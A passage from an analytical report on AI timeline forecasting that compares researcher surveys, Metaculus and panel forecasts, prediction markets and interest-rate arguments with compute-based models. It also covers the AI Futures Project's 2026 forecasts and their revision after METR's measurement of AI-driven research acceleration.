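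One fix is to limit extreme answers, for instance by raising everything below 1% to 1% and lowering everything above 99% to 99%. Adamczewski tried this and found that the choice of cut-offs largely determined the result. With cut-offs of about 10% and 90%, the geometric mean roughly matched the ordinary mean. He thought those cut-offs were too severe, since the survey asks people for their 10% and 90% dates.

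### Why the researchers' dates are later

The surveyed researchers' date for full automation of labor (FAOL) is 73 years later than the date from Davidson's model, but their date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) is only 4 years later. The other 69 years separate the researchers' own answers to two differently worded questions. Any explanation of why researchers expect AI later than the compute models do therefore has to account for either a fairly small gap or an effect of wording.

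Most researchers may not be extrapolating compute, and the history of their answers supports this. From 2016 to 2022 the HLMI date moved by only one year, although the compute used in the largest training runs grew enormously. It then moved by 13 years between 2022 and 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. Anyone deriving a date from compute trends would have changed it more gradually. Forecasts for narrower tasks hardly changed between 2022 and 2023. For the 32 tasks in both surveys, the median dates moved earlier by an average of one year, and 11 of them moved later. Many respondents seem to have revised a general impression of AI without working out what it implied for particular tasks. Some forecasts did change before 2022, though. In a separate 2019 survey of 296 researchers, reported in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), respondents expected many milestones sooner than researchers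 had in 2016.

Researchers may instead have considered compute and doubted that it is enough. The 2023 survey asked how much slower AI progress would have been over the past decade with half as much of any one of five inputs. Respondents thought halving the fall in computing costs would have slowed progress the most, and halving researcher effort or algorithmic progress the least, but they considered all five inputs important. That is compatible with Cotra's model, where hardware prices, spending and algorithms each contribute roughly a third of the growth in effective compute. It fits less well with Epoch's later estimate that better algorithms alone triple training efficiency every year. Unusually many respondents answered 0% or 100%, which made Grace and colleagues suspect some had misunderstood the question.

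The evidence of disagreement is clearer for feedback, the mechanism that brings Davidson's date forward. In 2016, half of the respondents rated the argument for an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, as unlikely to be broadly correct. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025, in which academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than staff at the leading AI companies. A survey of conference authors probably reaches many more academics than company staff.

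The blogger thezvi, in *AI Impacts Survey*, described the 2023 results as a "very large survey full of contradictions", and the 69 years between the HLMI and FAOL forecasts are hard to defend. Carelessness seems an unlikely explanation, though, because careless answers should scatter in both directions, and the wording effects have pointed the same way in every survey. The same respondents also gave stable answers on another difficult subject. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, four differently worded questions about outcomes as bad as human extinction produced similar results in 2023, with a median of 5% on three and 10% on the fourth.

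It looks more as if respondents have no settled date in mind and construct one from the cues in the question. They may not know how much researchers disagree. Only 10% thought they disagreed "a lot" with the typical researcher about HLMI, although among those who gave dates, the middle 70% of answers for when HLMI would have a 50% chance of existing ranged from seven to 50 years away.

### Reasons to trust the surveys or the models

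The best reason to trust the surveys is that they do not depend on anyone's estimate of how much computation TAI needs. Respondents know the technology and can allow for obstacles that a compute model leaves out. The surveys also draw on thousands of people, while a few connected people built most of the models. The choice of conferences from which respondents are drawn does not seem to matter much, since expanding from two venues to six in 2023 had no notable effect on the opinions reported.

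The low response rate is a weakness, but it probably does not explain the late dates. A commenter on *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* argued that researchers unconcerned about AI risk may not have opened the invitation. Sarma and colleagues warn that surveys may overrepresent people optimistic about AI's potential. If the missing researchers expect slower progress, a complete sample would have given even later dates, widening the gap with the models.

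The models have the advantage that other people can find and correct particular mistakes in them. When Epoch measured faster growth in algorithms and spending, anyone could put the new figures into Cotra's or Davidson's model and see how much the forecast date changed. A survey respondent who answers "20 years" gives no reasons to check. Grace and colleagues caution that their respondents, though experts in AI research, may lack skill in forecasting.

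### The surveys against the results of 2026

The 2023 survey included 39 tasks, and respondents expected mathematics to take longest. They gave AI an even chance of proving theorems publishable in top journals within 22 years, by around 2045, and of solving a long-standing problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, within 27 years, by around 2050. Todd reports that the median for solving such a problem was about 2054 in the December 2024 survey. In September 2026, OpenAI announced an AI solution to the Millennium Prize problem on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow. By October, AI had solved hundreds of other open problems.

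An event can happen before its median forecast date without discrediting the forecast, so how far the forecast missed depends on how much probability the respondents gave to the early years. For HLMI, the median date for a 10% chance was a quarter as far away as the date for a 50% chance. If the answers about mathematics followed the same pattern, the 2024 respondents gave a solution a 10% chance by about mid-2032 and perhaps a few per cent by September 2026. Sarma and colleagues report that experts in a different survey, in 2025, were divided on the same question, with one quarter giving an 81% chance of AI solving a Millennium Prize problem by 2040 and another quarter giving only 30%.

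The 2023 respondents expected HLMI in 2047, three years before they expected AI to solve a famous mathematical problem. This order is possible, because machines could outperform people at every task and still fail at problems that no one has solved. But it suggests that respondents saw such mathematics as a final achievement of AI, whereas AI solved such a problem while plenty of ordinary human work was still beyond machines.

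Research on AI itself may be the next test of the two sets of forecasts. Survey respondents in 2023 expected AI to be able to research and write a high-quality machine-learning paper in 19 years, or about 2042. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, now expect AI to meet a much higher bar, Superhuman AI Researcher, about 15 years sooner, in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown.

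Modellers have also been wrong, sometimes predicting too little progress and sometimes too much. Biological anchors badly underestimated the growth of effective compute. *AI 2027*, a scenario by people who also build timeline models, predicted progress that was too fast. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) measured progress at about 65% of the predicted pace, and later raised the figure to about 75%. At 75%, something predicted to take a year takes 16 months. The survey respondents expected to wait about 30 years for a result that OpenAI announced after 21 months, though this was one of their worst misses and is weak evidence of their average error.

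The researchers' error about mathematics matters most for the cognitive work that the compute models forecast. It gives less reason to doubt the researchers' dates for physical tasks, such as wiring a new house, which they expected AI to be able to do by about 2040.

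## How the compute models compare with Metaculus, prediction markets and expert panels

Most respondents to the AI Impacts surveys are researchers with no particular practice at forecasting. Forecasting platforms and panels draw more on people who regularly put probabilities on events and revise them when news arrives. The most recent forecasts from these platforms and panels range from 2027 to 2050, about as wide a range as the compute models give.

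### Metaculus since 2020

Unlike traders in a prediction market, Metaculus users stake no money. They submit probability distributions over dates, which the site combines into a community forecast. Metaculus has two long-running questions about AGI. A user, Anthony (2020), wrote the easier one, about "weakly general AI", a single system that can do what a typical college graduate finds easy. According to The Decoder, the system must solve the mathematics part of the SAT, an American college entrance exam, from a picture, and explore all 24 rooms of the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. The other question, Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020), has stricter criteria, including a two-hour Turing test in which judges do their best to tell the system from a person.

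The medians below come from Metaculus, The Decoder, Hadshar, Longterm Wiki and *When do experts think human-level AI will be created?*, a guide to published forecasts.

| Date of forecast | Weakly general AI | General AI |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2020 | 2050 | – |
| October 2022 | 2028 | 2040 |
| Early 2025 | – | April 2030 |
| July 2025 | 2027 | 2033 |
| October 2025 | – | June 2033 |
| March 2026 | – | September 2032 |
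| Mid-2026 | September 2027 | November 2030 |

The latest change came mostly from the late end of the distribution. Between October 2025 and mid-2026, the date for a 75% chance of general AI moved from June 2045 to October 2036, while the date for a 25% chance moved by less than seven months, to March 2028. The median is now within two years of the revised Direct Approach's estimate of 2029, and more than 20 years earlier than the biological anchors median.

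A community forecast can also change because different people take part. Epoch AI counted 314 forecasters on the general-AI question in October 2022, and there are now about 1,900. The change in participants is probably not the main explanation, because well-known forecasters who have published at least two dates shifted theirs in a similar sequence. In 2023 and 2024, most moved their dates earlier. In 2025, Kokotajlo, Lifland, the forecaster Peter Wildeford and Dario Amodei, now chief executive of Anthropic, moved theirs later, and only Todd moved his earlier. Everyone who revised their dates between January and April 2026 moved them earlier. However, these forecasters define AGI differently, and some changed their definitions between forecasts.

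The Decoder once reported a median forecast of January 2026 for the weakly general AI question, down from October 2042 about a year before, but the question was still open in mid-2026. By then AI could do mathematics far beyond the SAT, so one of the narrower criteria probably kept the question from resolving.

The Metaculus forecasts are also slightly inconsistent with each other. On another question, the median forecast for the gap between weakly general AI and superintelligence is 28 months. Adding that gap to the September 2027 forecast for weakly general AI puts superintelligence in January 2030, ten months before the forecast for the first general AI. A commenter on *Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10* noticed a similar inconsistency in earlier forecasts. Some of the inconsistency may be harmless, since medians of skewed distributions do not add up exactly and only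 357 people answered the question about the gap.

AGI in these questions also doesn't have to be transformative. The 35 people who forecast world economic growth five years after AGI gave a median of 7.4% a year, about half the 15% that counted as TAI in the survey after the XPT. A Metaculus forecast and a compute model can therefore give the same date for different events.

### Samotsvety, LEAP and Sentinel

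In September 2022, eleven members of the Samotsvety team gave AGI a 32% chance within 20 years and a 73% chance by 2100. Individual 20-year estimates ranged from 10% to 70%. The team dropped the highest and lowest answers and took the geometric mean of the odds of the rest (Samotsvety, 2022). When Epoch AI asked for an update in January 2023, eight members answered. Samotsvety (2023) reports average probabilities of 31% by 2030, 63% by 2050 and 81% by 2100. The members' median dates average 2041, but two of them, 2050 and 2060, pull that average up, and the middle of the eight is 2038.

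The milestone changed between the two forecasts. In 2022 it was an economic transformation as profound as the one that would follow from cheap AI that can fully substitute for human labour. In 2023 it was an AI that passes an adversarial Turing test against a person in the top 5% for general knowledge, who can consult experts. A commenter on Yagudin, Mann and Sempere's *Update to Samotsvety AGI timelines* (2023) objected that judges might still be able to tell an AI from a person long after it had transformed the economy, and that an AI could pass the test and have little economic effect. Yagudin replied that the forecasters had instructions to follow the spirit of the definition.

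The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed a much larger panel, its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), in April and May 2026 and published the results in June in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. The report defines AGI as a commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost. Panelists forecast when a majority of the panel would agree that such a system exists. The median expert gave this an 80% chance of happening before 2100. If it happens, the median expert's forecast was a median year of 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

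The 2050 date assumes that AGI arrives this century, so it is not directly comparable with a compute model's median. Multiplying the experts' probabilities by 80% gives about 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, which puts their overall median in the late 2050s. Biological anchors is the closest compute model, with 47% by 2050.

Other answers from the same panel suggest earlier dates. On average, experts gave a 35% chance that by 2040 AI's effect on society would be at least on the scale of agriculture's, which is close to the definition of TAI. That is well above the 20% for AGI by 2039, perhaps because AI could transform society before it outperforms professionals in every occupation. The experts also expected slow growth in METR's time horizon, the measure that the AI Futures Project's model extrapolates. Their median forecast was that by the end of 2026 AI would complete tasks of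 up to 3.4 hours with 80% success. Before the survey closed, METR had already published a result of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

*‘I was seriously wrong’* (Croxton, 2026) reported in November that Sentinel, another forecasting group, had moved its forecast for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028. That is close to the 2027 date Lifland and colleagues give for a Superhuman AI Researcher, but about 20 years earlier than the LEAP medians. The milestones don't explain the gap with LEAP, since superhuman AI sounds at least as demanding as LEAP's AGI. Timing may explain some of it, because the LEAP survey closed four months before AI solved a Millennium Prize problem. The larger disagreement is probably about how much AI will speed up AI research.

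### Why a market price may mislead

A prediction market sells contracts that pay a fixed sum if an event happens. If a contract that pays $1 if AGI arrives by 2036 costs 35 cents, people usually take the price to mean that AGI has a 35% chance of arriving by then. Anyone who disagrees can expect to profit by buying the contract if they think the chance is higher, or betting against it if they think the chance is lower.

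This works less well over long periods, because traders' money is locked up until the market resolves. Suppose the contract runs for ten years and safe bonds pay 4% a year. A sceptic who gives AGI a 5% chance can bet against it for 65 cents and expects to get back 95 cents in 2036. That is a return of 3.9% a year, slightly less than the bonds pay. A few enthusiasts could therefore keep the price at 35 cents, and the sceptic would have no financial reason to correct it.

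An exchange can reduce this problem by paying interest on traders' stakes, but it can't control what the winnings will be worth. A bet that AGI will arrive pays out only if it does. By then, traders may be so rich that an extra dollar hardly matters, or they may not be alive to collect it. Traders who consider this will pay less for the contract than their probability of AGI would justify.

Many of the markets also have small stakes. Manifold's play-money market *When will the first general AI system be devised* copies the Metaculus question and has 23 traders. Its expected date was 2036 in both 2025 and 2026, although the Metaculus median moved by more than two years between October 2025 and mid-2026. Manifold's expected date is a mean, which tends to be later than a median.

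Real-money prediction markets offer prices for nearer dates. TechBullion reports that in January 2026 Kalshi traders gave a 40% chance that OpenAI would achieve AGI by 2030, and that Polymarket traders gave a 9% chance of AGI by 2027. The Kalshi contract covers only one company, so the chance that any company achieves AGI by 2030 should be at least as high. TechBullion is a weak source for these figures, since it also seems to date Samotsvety's 2023 update to 2026.

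Traders have to forecast the resolution of the question as well as the technology. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, complains that prediction markets and Metaculus keep frustrating their users over resolution criteria. In Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?*, the price implies a 76% chance that the system that resolves the general-AI question will not be general enough for the market's creator to call it AGI. Only seven people have traded on it. Manifold's main AGI market has another milestone again, a high-quality adversarial Turing test, according to Manifold's *Will we get AGI before 2026?*

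Some dashboards merge forecasts from several platforms. *When do experts think human-level AI will be created?* links to one and describes its combined timeline as inconsistent. Averaging can reduce the effect of one platform's quirks, but it can also mix different milestones. For example, Metaculus's 2027 for weakly general AI, its 2030 for general AI and Manifold's 2036 average to 2031. Two of these three forecasts also depend on the same resolution criteria, so any flaw in those criteria affects both.

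### Reading timelines from interest rates

The bond market is far larger than any prediction market, and Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argued that it contains information about AI timelines. People who expect to be much richer in future have less reason to save, and so do people who expect to die. Either expectation should raise real interest rates, which are rates after inflation. *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023), the academic version of their argument, bases it on standard asset-pricing theory. In a simple form of that theory,

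real interest rate ≈ impatience + γ × growth of consumption + yearly risk of extinction

where γ measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. Real rates over 30 to 50 years were low. Chow and colleagues concluded that either TAI was unlikely in that period or markets were badly underestimating it.

*Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) uses the real interest rates of May 2023, 1.2% for one year and 1.6% for 30 years, as evidence that transformative AGI will arrive late. The one-year rate is poor evidence because the formula relates it only to growth and risk over the coming year.

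The 30-year rate is more relevant, but it cannot distinguish moderate probabilities very well. Suppose lenders think TAI has a probability *p* of arriving before a bond matures in *T* years, and that the repayment would then be worth nothing to them. They will pay only (1 − *p*) times the usual price, which raises the yearly interest rate by

−ln(1 − *p*) / *T*

This is the largest effect the argument allows, since a repayment cannot be worth less than nothing. It adds 0.4 percentage points to the 30-year interest rate if *p* is 11%, the semi-informative priors figure for 2050, and 2.1 points if *p* is 47%, the biological anchors figure. If *p* is 90%, it adds 7.7 points. The actual rate was 1.6%, so a 90% chance would imply a rate without AI of about −6%, which is hard to believe. Biological anchors would imply about −0.5%, which is low, but one-year real rates had been mostly negative for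 the previous decade. Interest rates are therefore good evidence that bond traders did not think TAI was nearly certain by the early 2050s, but much weaker evidence about whether they agreed with Cotra or Davidson.

Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth can take different forms. The argument for higher interest rates assumes that an extra dollar will be worth less after transformative AI (TAI). But if TAI brings new goods that people badly want, such as treatments that greatly extend life, people have a reason to save for them. Someone who fears extinction may also keep saving, because the savings will matter if the catastrophe does not happen.

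*Pricing Transformative AI* (2025) builds on Chow and colleagues' argument and points out that beliefs about TAI should affect even assets with no direct connection to AI, such as US Treasury bonds. Researchers can look for this effect around new model releases. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) reports that long-term Treasury yields fell around closed-model releases by leading labs, but rose by roughly 0.1 percentage points around the median release of an open-weight model, which anyone can download. The cumulative effect over both kinds of release was hard to distinguish from zero.

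By the formula above, if the probability of TAI starts low, a 0.1-point rise in a 30-year rate corresponds to an increase of at least three percentage points in that probability. The fall in yields around closed models is harder to explain. If new models bring TAI closer, yields should rise, unless traders had expected better models.

### What a match shows when forecasters have read the models

Agreement between a platform and a compute model would be strong confirmation if the forecasters had reached their date independently. Samotsvety is the best-documented example of forecasters who did not. In 2023, some members still gave substantial weight to semi-informative priors, but the group had moved towards direct considerations such as likely progress each year. Its probability of AGI by late 2042 rose from 32% to slightly over 50%, though part of that rise may come from a change in the milestone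 rather than from the shift towards inside-view models.

Some of the influence also comes through individuals. The Samotsvety member who ran the group's 2022 exercise gave more weight to AI risk forecasts by people such as Cotra than to the group's own aggregate. 80,000 Hours notes that Lifland, one of Samotsvety's leaders, later worked on the forecasts for *AI 2027*.

In October 2022 the Metaculus median for general AI was 2040, the same as Cotra's new personal median. This agreement is weaker evidence the more heavily Metaculus users relied on Cotra's forecast. If they gave her date 90% of the weight and their own evidence 10%, evidence pointing to a date 20 years from hers would put their forecast only two years from hers. Nobody has measured the real weight. The same Samotsvety member guessed that fewer than 20% of Metaculus's AI forecasters had done as much work as reading one long report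 on AI risk, so many of them may know the compute models only through other people's forecasts.

A forecast can also easily match one of the compute models. Their medians are spread so evenly between 2028 and 2052 that any date from 2026 to 2057 is within five years of at least one.

However, people who read the compute models do not always agree with them. In a 2023 discussion, Kokotajlo, Cotra and Erdil, who all know the models well, gave median dates for TAI of 2027, 2036 and 2073. Forecasters can also use information that the models leave out. Samotsvety thought AGI by 2030 would be roughly 20% more likely without a conflict between China and Taiwan, a risk that none of the main compute models includes.

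Changes in forecasts over time are therefore more informative than agreement between them at one moment. During 2025, the Metaculus median shifted to a date three years later, while the default forecast of the Direct Approach stayed at 2029, so Metaculus users were not simply copying that model. But Kokotajlo and Lifland, who build the AI Futures Project's model, also moved their forecasts to later dates that year. The Metaculus users may have followed them, or both groups may have reacted to the same news.

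## The AI Futures Project's weighted mixture of 2026

Kokotajlo and Lifland changed both their dates and their methods in this period. By August 2026 the AI Futures Project was running one model in three ways and averaging the results. Within three months the group had a measurement to compare with this combined forecast, while most combined timelines will stay untested for decades.

### From *AI 2027* to a single model

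Two methods produced the timeline forecast behind *AI 2027* in April 2025. Both forecast the arrival of a "superhuman coder", a milestone similar to the Automated Coder (AC) but somewhat harder to reach. The first, time horizon extension, continued the trend in the length of coding tasks that AI can complete until the tasks seemed long enough. The second, benchmarks and gaps, forecast when AI would top out on a set of research-engineering tests, then added time for each way real software work is harder than the tests. The model's output was December 2028. Lifland chose 2030 because he suspected there were mistakes he had not found. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Kokotajlo's median had moved to 2028, with 2027 still the most likely year.

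The main criticism came from the blogger titotal in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*. It concerned the possibility that the trend is superexponential, meaning that each doubling of task length takes less time than the one before. In the *AI 2027* version, each doubling took 10% less time. If the first doubling takes five months, all of them together take 50 months, so the model has AI doing infinitely long tasks by then, whatever task length it starts from. The assumption therefore largely determined the date, and titotal thought the evidence for it was weak. Lifland updated the model in June 2025, but titotal thought the update answered only some of the objections.

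In December 2025 the AI Futures Project replaced these methods with a single model that covers progress from the automation of coding to superintelligence. It predicted full coding automation three to five years later than the *AI 2027* model had. Much of the delay came from assuming that AI would speed up research less before that point. Kokotajlo's median for full coding automation was now late 2029, and Lifland's was early 2032.

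The new model still estimated when AC would arrive by extrapolating task length. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) counts 33 parameters in it and points out that one of them, which controls how superexponential the trend is, can move the predicted date from 2028 to 2049. METR suggested relying on more direct measures, such as how much AI speeds up the people who use it.

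AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved the dates earlier again in April, mainly because task lengths had been growing faster than Kokotajlo and Lifland expected. It gives Kokotajlo's median as mid-2028 and Lifland's as mid-2030. Kokotajlo had also lowered the task length he thought AC required, from three years of human work to one, because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him. With his doubling time of four months, that change alone makes AC about six months earlier.

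### Three anchors for one milestone

Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, kept the model and added two more ways of estimating how much effective compute AC needs. The August forecast has four steps:

1. The model projects effective compute, including the extra growth that comes from AI doing some of the research.
2. Each of three anchors (task length, coding speed-up and company revenue) sets the effective compute at which AC arrives.
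3. The authors run the model separately with each anchor, which gives three timeline distributions.
4. Each author chooses weights for the three and takes the weighted mixture, which is a linear pool.

The authors give the most weight to coding speed-up.

Task length is the best measured of the three, but nobody knows what length corresponds to AC, or whether any finite length does. It may also be a poor guide to ordinary work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared such estimates with internal data from OpenAI and Google, and found them 33 and 41 times longer than the tasks AI completed there with 80% success. If task length doubles every four months, a factor of 33 equals about 20 months of progress. This gap delays AC only to the extent that the modeller's threshold doesn't already allow for it.

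The revenue anchor assumes that the leading AI developer's revenue grows exponentially with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. So far, revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 points, which is about a year's progress. The authors expect growth to slow, so they use five- to sevenfold a year. They then guess the company's revenue when it first reaches AC. At these growth rates, a guess ten times too high would put AC 14 to 17 months too late. Revenue also depends on prices and on how much of its computing power a company uses to serve customers, so it is the least direct measure of coding ability.

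Coding speed-up, or "uplift", is how many times faster AI makes the programmers at a leading company. It gets the most weight because its value at AC is easier to estimate than a task length or a revenue figure, and because the AI Futures Project thinks the amount by which uplift exceeds 1 grows fairly steadily at an exponential rate. In the full model, the current growth rate of uplift determines how far AI is from being able to do every kind of coding task alone.

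A commenter on the August post questioned the link between speed-up and replacement. If AI did 95% of a programmer's work instantly and people did the rest, coding would go 20 times faster, but a company that fired its programmers would finish nothing. The full model includes a parameter meant to capture this, which describes how spread out the difficulty of coding tasks is, including a possible long tail of tasks that AI learns last. Today's speed-up provides little information about that tail.

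### Kokotajlo's numbers for the speed-up

The authors also published a version that needs only three numbers. If *u* is the speed-up now, *U* the speed-up at AC and *d* the time in which the excess over 1 doubles, then

time to AC = d × log₂((U − 1) / (u − 1))

Kokotajlo's median estimates were a speed-up of 2 now, a speed-up of 20 at AC, and a doubling time of five months for the speed-up's excess over 1. That excess has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. If the count starts in August 2026, AC would arrive in May 2028.

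The table changes his inputs, using other figures that the authors discuss:

| Speed-up now | Doubling time | Speed-up at AC | AC arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 months | 20 | May 2028 |
| 2 | 5 months | 32 (the full model's median) | September 2028 |
| 2 | 3.5 months | 20 | November 2027 |
| 1.04 | 5 months | 20 | Spring 2030 |
| 4 | 3.5 months | 20 | May 2027 |

Raising the threshold from 20 to 32 delays the formula's forecast by only four months, but the forecast is more sensitive to the estimate of the present speed-up. METR had measured a speed-up of 1.04 to 1.2, which is probably too low because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. Anthropic's staff estimated theirs at 4 in an April survey. The two ends of this range give dates three years apart when only the doubling time changes with them.

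The doubling time is also based mostly on reports from Anthropic's staff. Their reported speed-up rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, so the excess over 1 grew twelvefold, doubling about every two months. Lifland and colleagues lengthened this to 3.5 months because the later survey covered an unusually strong model, Mythos Preview. The two surveys are not quite comparable, because the first figure is a median among heavy users of Anthropic's coding tool and the second is a geometric mean. Kokotajlo chose five months, partly in deference to Lifland and Greenblatt, who thought the excess was growing more slowly.

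### The weighted forecasts

The mixture was not the last step. Each author adjusted its output for whatever they thought the model left out, on the assumption that development would go as fast as technically feasible:

| Author | 10% chance of AC by | 50% by | 90% by | Adjustment to the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 | One month earlier, slightly more confident |
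| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 | Less confident |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 | Later, for unknown mistakes and possible shortages of training data |

Kokotajlo's adjustment gave his mixture a median of about December 2027, five months earlier than the date from his three-number version. In the full model, the doubling time shortens as AI takes over more of the research, and this more than offsets the model's higher threshold.

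The three forecasters disagree far more about how late AC could arrive than about how soon, with 90% dates 40 years apart and 10% dates five months apart. They did not average their forecasts, but an equal-weight linear pool, interpolated linearly between the dates in the table, reaches 50% around the end of 2028.

### Agreement between the three runs

The three anchors gave similar dates for AC, which surprised the authors. Kokotajlo was struck that they agreed "independently". He had guessed the parameters without working out the dates they implied, and he took the agreement as some reason for more confidence. He found further support in *AI 2027*, since progress at 75% of the scenario's pace would bring AC in mid-2027.

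In a more cautious footnote to the same post, the authors say they may have unknowingly chosen parameters that confirmed their existing views. They tried to choose parameters before looking at results, but Lifland had seen the simple version's output before setting his speed-up parameters. They all knew their own earlier forecasts, too. Even without calculating anything, someone who already expects AC in 2028 may find a revenue threshold implausible if it is far above what companies could earn by then.

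Agreement among the three runs does not make the mixture narrower than the individual curves, because a linear pool of identical curves is the same curve. Kokotajlo added the extra confidence by hand afterwards, so it is justified only to the extent that the runs were independent.

They shared most of their machinery:

- All three used the same projections of computation and research staff, which the authors had last updated in December 2025.
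- All three used the same equations for how coding labour, research taste (skill in choosing experiments) and computation combine to produce better algorithms.
- Today's coding speed-up was an input to every run, because the model needs it to work out how much AI is already contributing.
- The same authors picked the parameters, and much of the newer evidence, on speed-up and revenue alike, came from one company, Anthropic.

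An anchor therefore sets only the distance to AC in effective compute. In the simple version, AC is 21 months of progress away at 15 ECI points a year, which puts it about 27 points above the August 2026 level. If the index rose by 30 points a year instead, covering that distance would take less than 11 months. The faster growth would also apply to the other two anchors and bring their dates closer, so agreement between the three could not reveal an error in the growth rate.

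### The measurement of November 2026

The test came from METR, whose staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic between August and October. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR acknowledges that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR's conclusions relied on. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration.

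Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the rate of improvement on Anthropic's version of the ECI at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. If AI accounts for 80% of the 0.9 increase, AI alone makes progress about 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI. Lifland and colleagues used that figure in their November update. Even Kokotajlo's August distribution, the most aggressive of the three, had put less than 4% probability on a speed-up of at least 1.7 times by November.

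This is a speed-up of overall progress, which takes much more than making each employee 1.7 times as productive, because progress also depends on computation for experiments, which faster programmers do not add. In August Kokotajlo had already estimated a twofold speed-up in coding. The surprise was how much of it had carried over into faster progress on the models themselves.

The size of the surprise depends on METR's numbers, which are rough. METR would not have been surprised by an overall acceleration of 1.3 or 3. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate falls to 1.4 when models from other developers are included. If AI still accounted for 80% of the acceleration, its contribution would then be 1.3 instead of 1.7. That share is also a guess. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, but Tadepalli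 (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, argues that more computation for experiments probably explains some of it. If so, the August model was wrong by less than it appears.

### Six new estimates

Lifland and colleagues responded with five simple models and a filtered version of the old one. They switched to a later milestone, the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR), which Kokotajlo had given a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

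| Method | What it extends | Median or predicted date for SAR |
|---|---|---|
| Research taste | Recent growth in AI's skill at choosing experiments, in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Labour speed-up | Staff reports of their own productivity, exponentially | Mid-2028 |
| Automation levels | Anthropic's figures for how much of its research work AI does | Late 2027 |
| Speed-up per ECI point | The growing effect of each extra point on research | July or December 2027 |
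| Davidson's toy model | Feedback from AI research to better AI | Some time in 2027 |
| Filtered AI Futures Model | Simulated futures that match the 1.7 | February 2027 |

Only one of the two dates for research taste allows for uncertainty in the parameters. Of the two dates for speed-up per ECI point, one assumes that staff reports are accurate, and the other assumes that all the meaningful automation happened in the past year. Davidson's model applies only if software improvements can keep accelerating without more hardware.

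Filtering simulates many futures with the August parameters, discards those in which AI's speed-up in November 2026 does not match METR's figure, and reads the SAR date from the rest. In probability terms, it replaces P(SAR by year t) with P(SAR by year t | speed-up of 1.7 in November 2026). In the remaining futures, AI typically matches a median human researcher's taste by September 2026, which helps explain their early SAR dates. Also requiring a speed-up of 1.2 in May led to later SAR dates, because futures that fit both figures tend to have slower growth than those that fit only the November figure.

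This filtering is a proper way to update the model if its structure is right. But fewer than one in 25 of Kokotajlo's simulated futures reached a speed-up of 1.7, so the result rests on unusual combinations of parameters. If the model missed the speed-up because one of its equations is wrong, filtering will select the parameters that best reproduce the effect of the missing mechanism, and these may forecast later progress poorly. This makes the simple models a useful check, although they leave out much of the feedback.

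The authors forecast that SAR will probably arrive in 2027, and they give a 35–65% chance that AI better than top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks (TED-AI) will arrive before 2028. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) agreed with the direction but put the chance of SAR in 2027 somewhat below 50%, and complained that Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing this pace for months before METR confirmed it.

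The new estimates have common inputs too. Most use METR's report or Anthropic's own data, and several assume that research taste keeps improving at a rate measured on tasks with clear answers. ronbodkin (2026), in *AI Takeoff*, built a variant that splits taste into judging which small experiments will work at full scale and judging whether a measured gain is worth having. If the second skill, which is harder to check, improves a sixth as fast as the first, the forecast for TED-AI moves from June 2027 to February 2029. Tadepalli points out that METR measured the automation of AI research, which provides little evidence about whether a superhuman researcher could quickly master fields where data are scarce.

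### Why the August model was too slow

Lifland and colleagues looked for the error in both the model's parameters and its structure but reached no firm conclusion. One of their leading candidates concerns how coding behaves as AI approaches the AC level. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) mentions a stronger coding speed-up than expected and better performance at AI research as possible causes.

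Davidson also splits the feedback into three links: better models supply more research labour, more labour produces more research, and more research produces better models. He thinks the first link is much stronger than he had believed, but the second is only slightly stronger, because a shortage of computation for experiments could still slow research later. Some recent gains, such as those from reinforcement learning, belong to the third link because they came from progress becoming easier. Anyone who accepts that progress has sped up but doubts that AI supplied the extra labour should therefore revise their view of the third link more.

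All three links were in the part of the model that the August runs shared, so different weights would have helped little. The run anchored to the coding speed-up had the largest of the three weights, so its weight was at least a third. If the mixture assigned a probability of less than 4% to a speed-up of 1.7, that run assigned it less than 12%.

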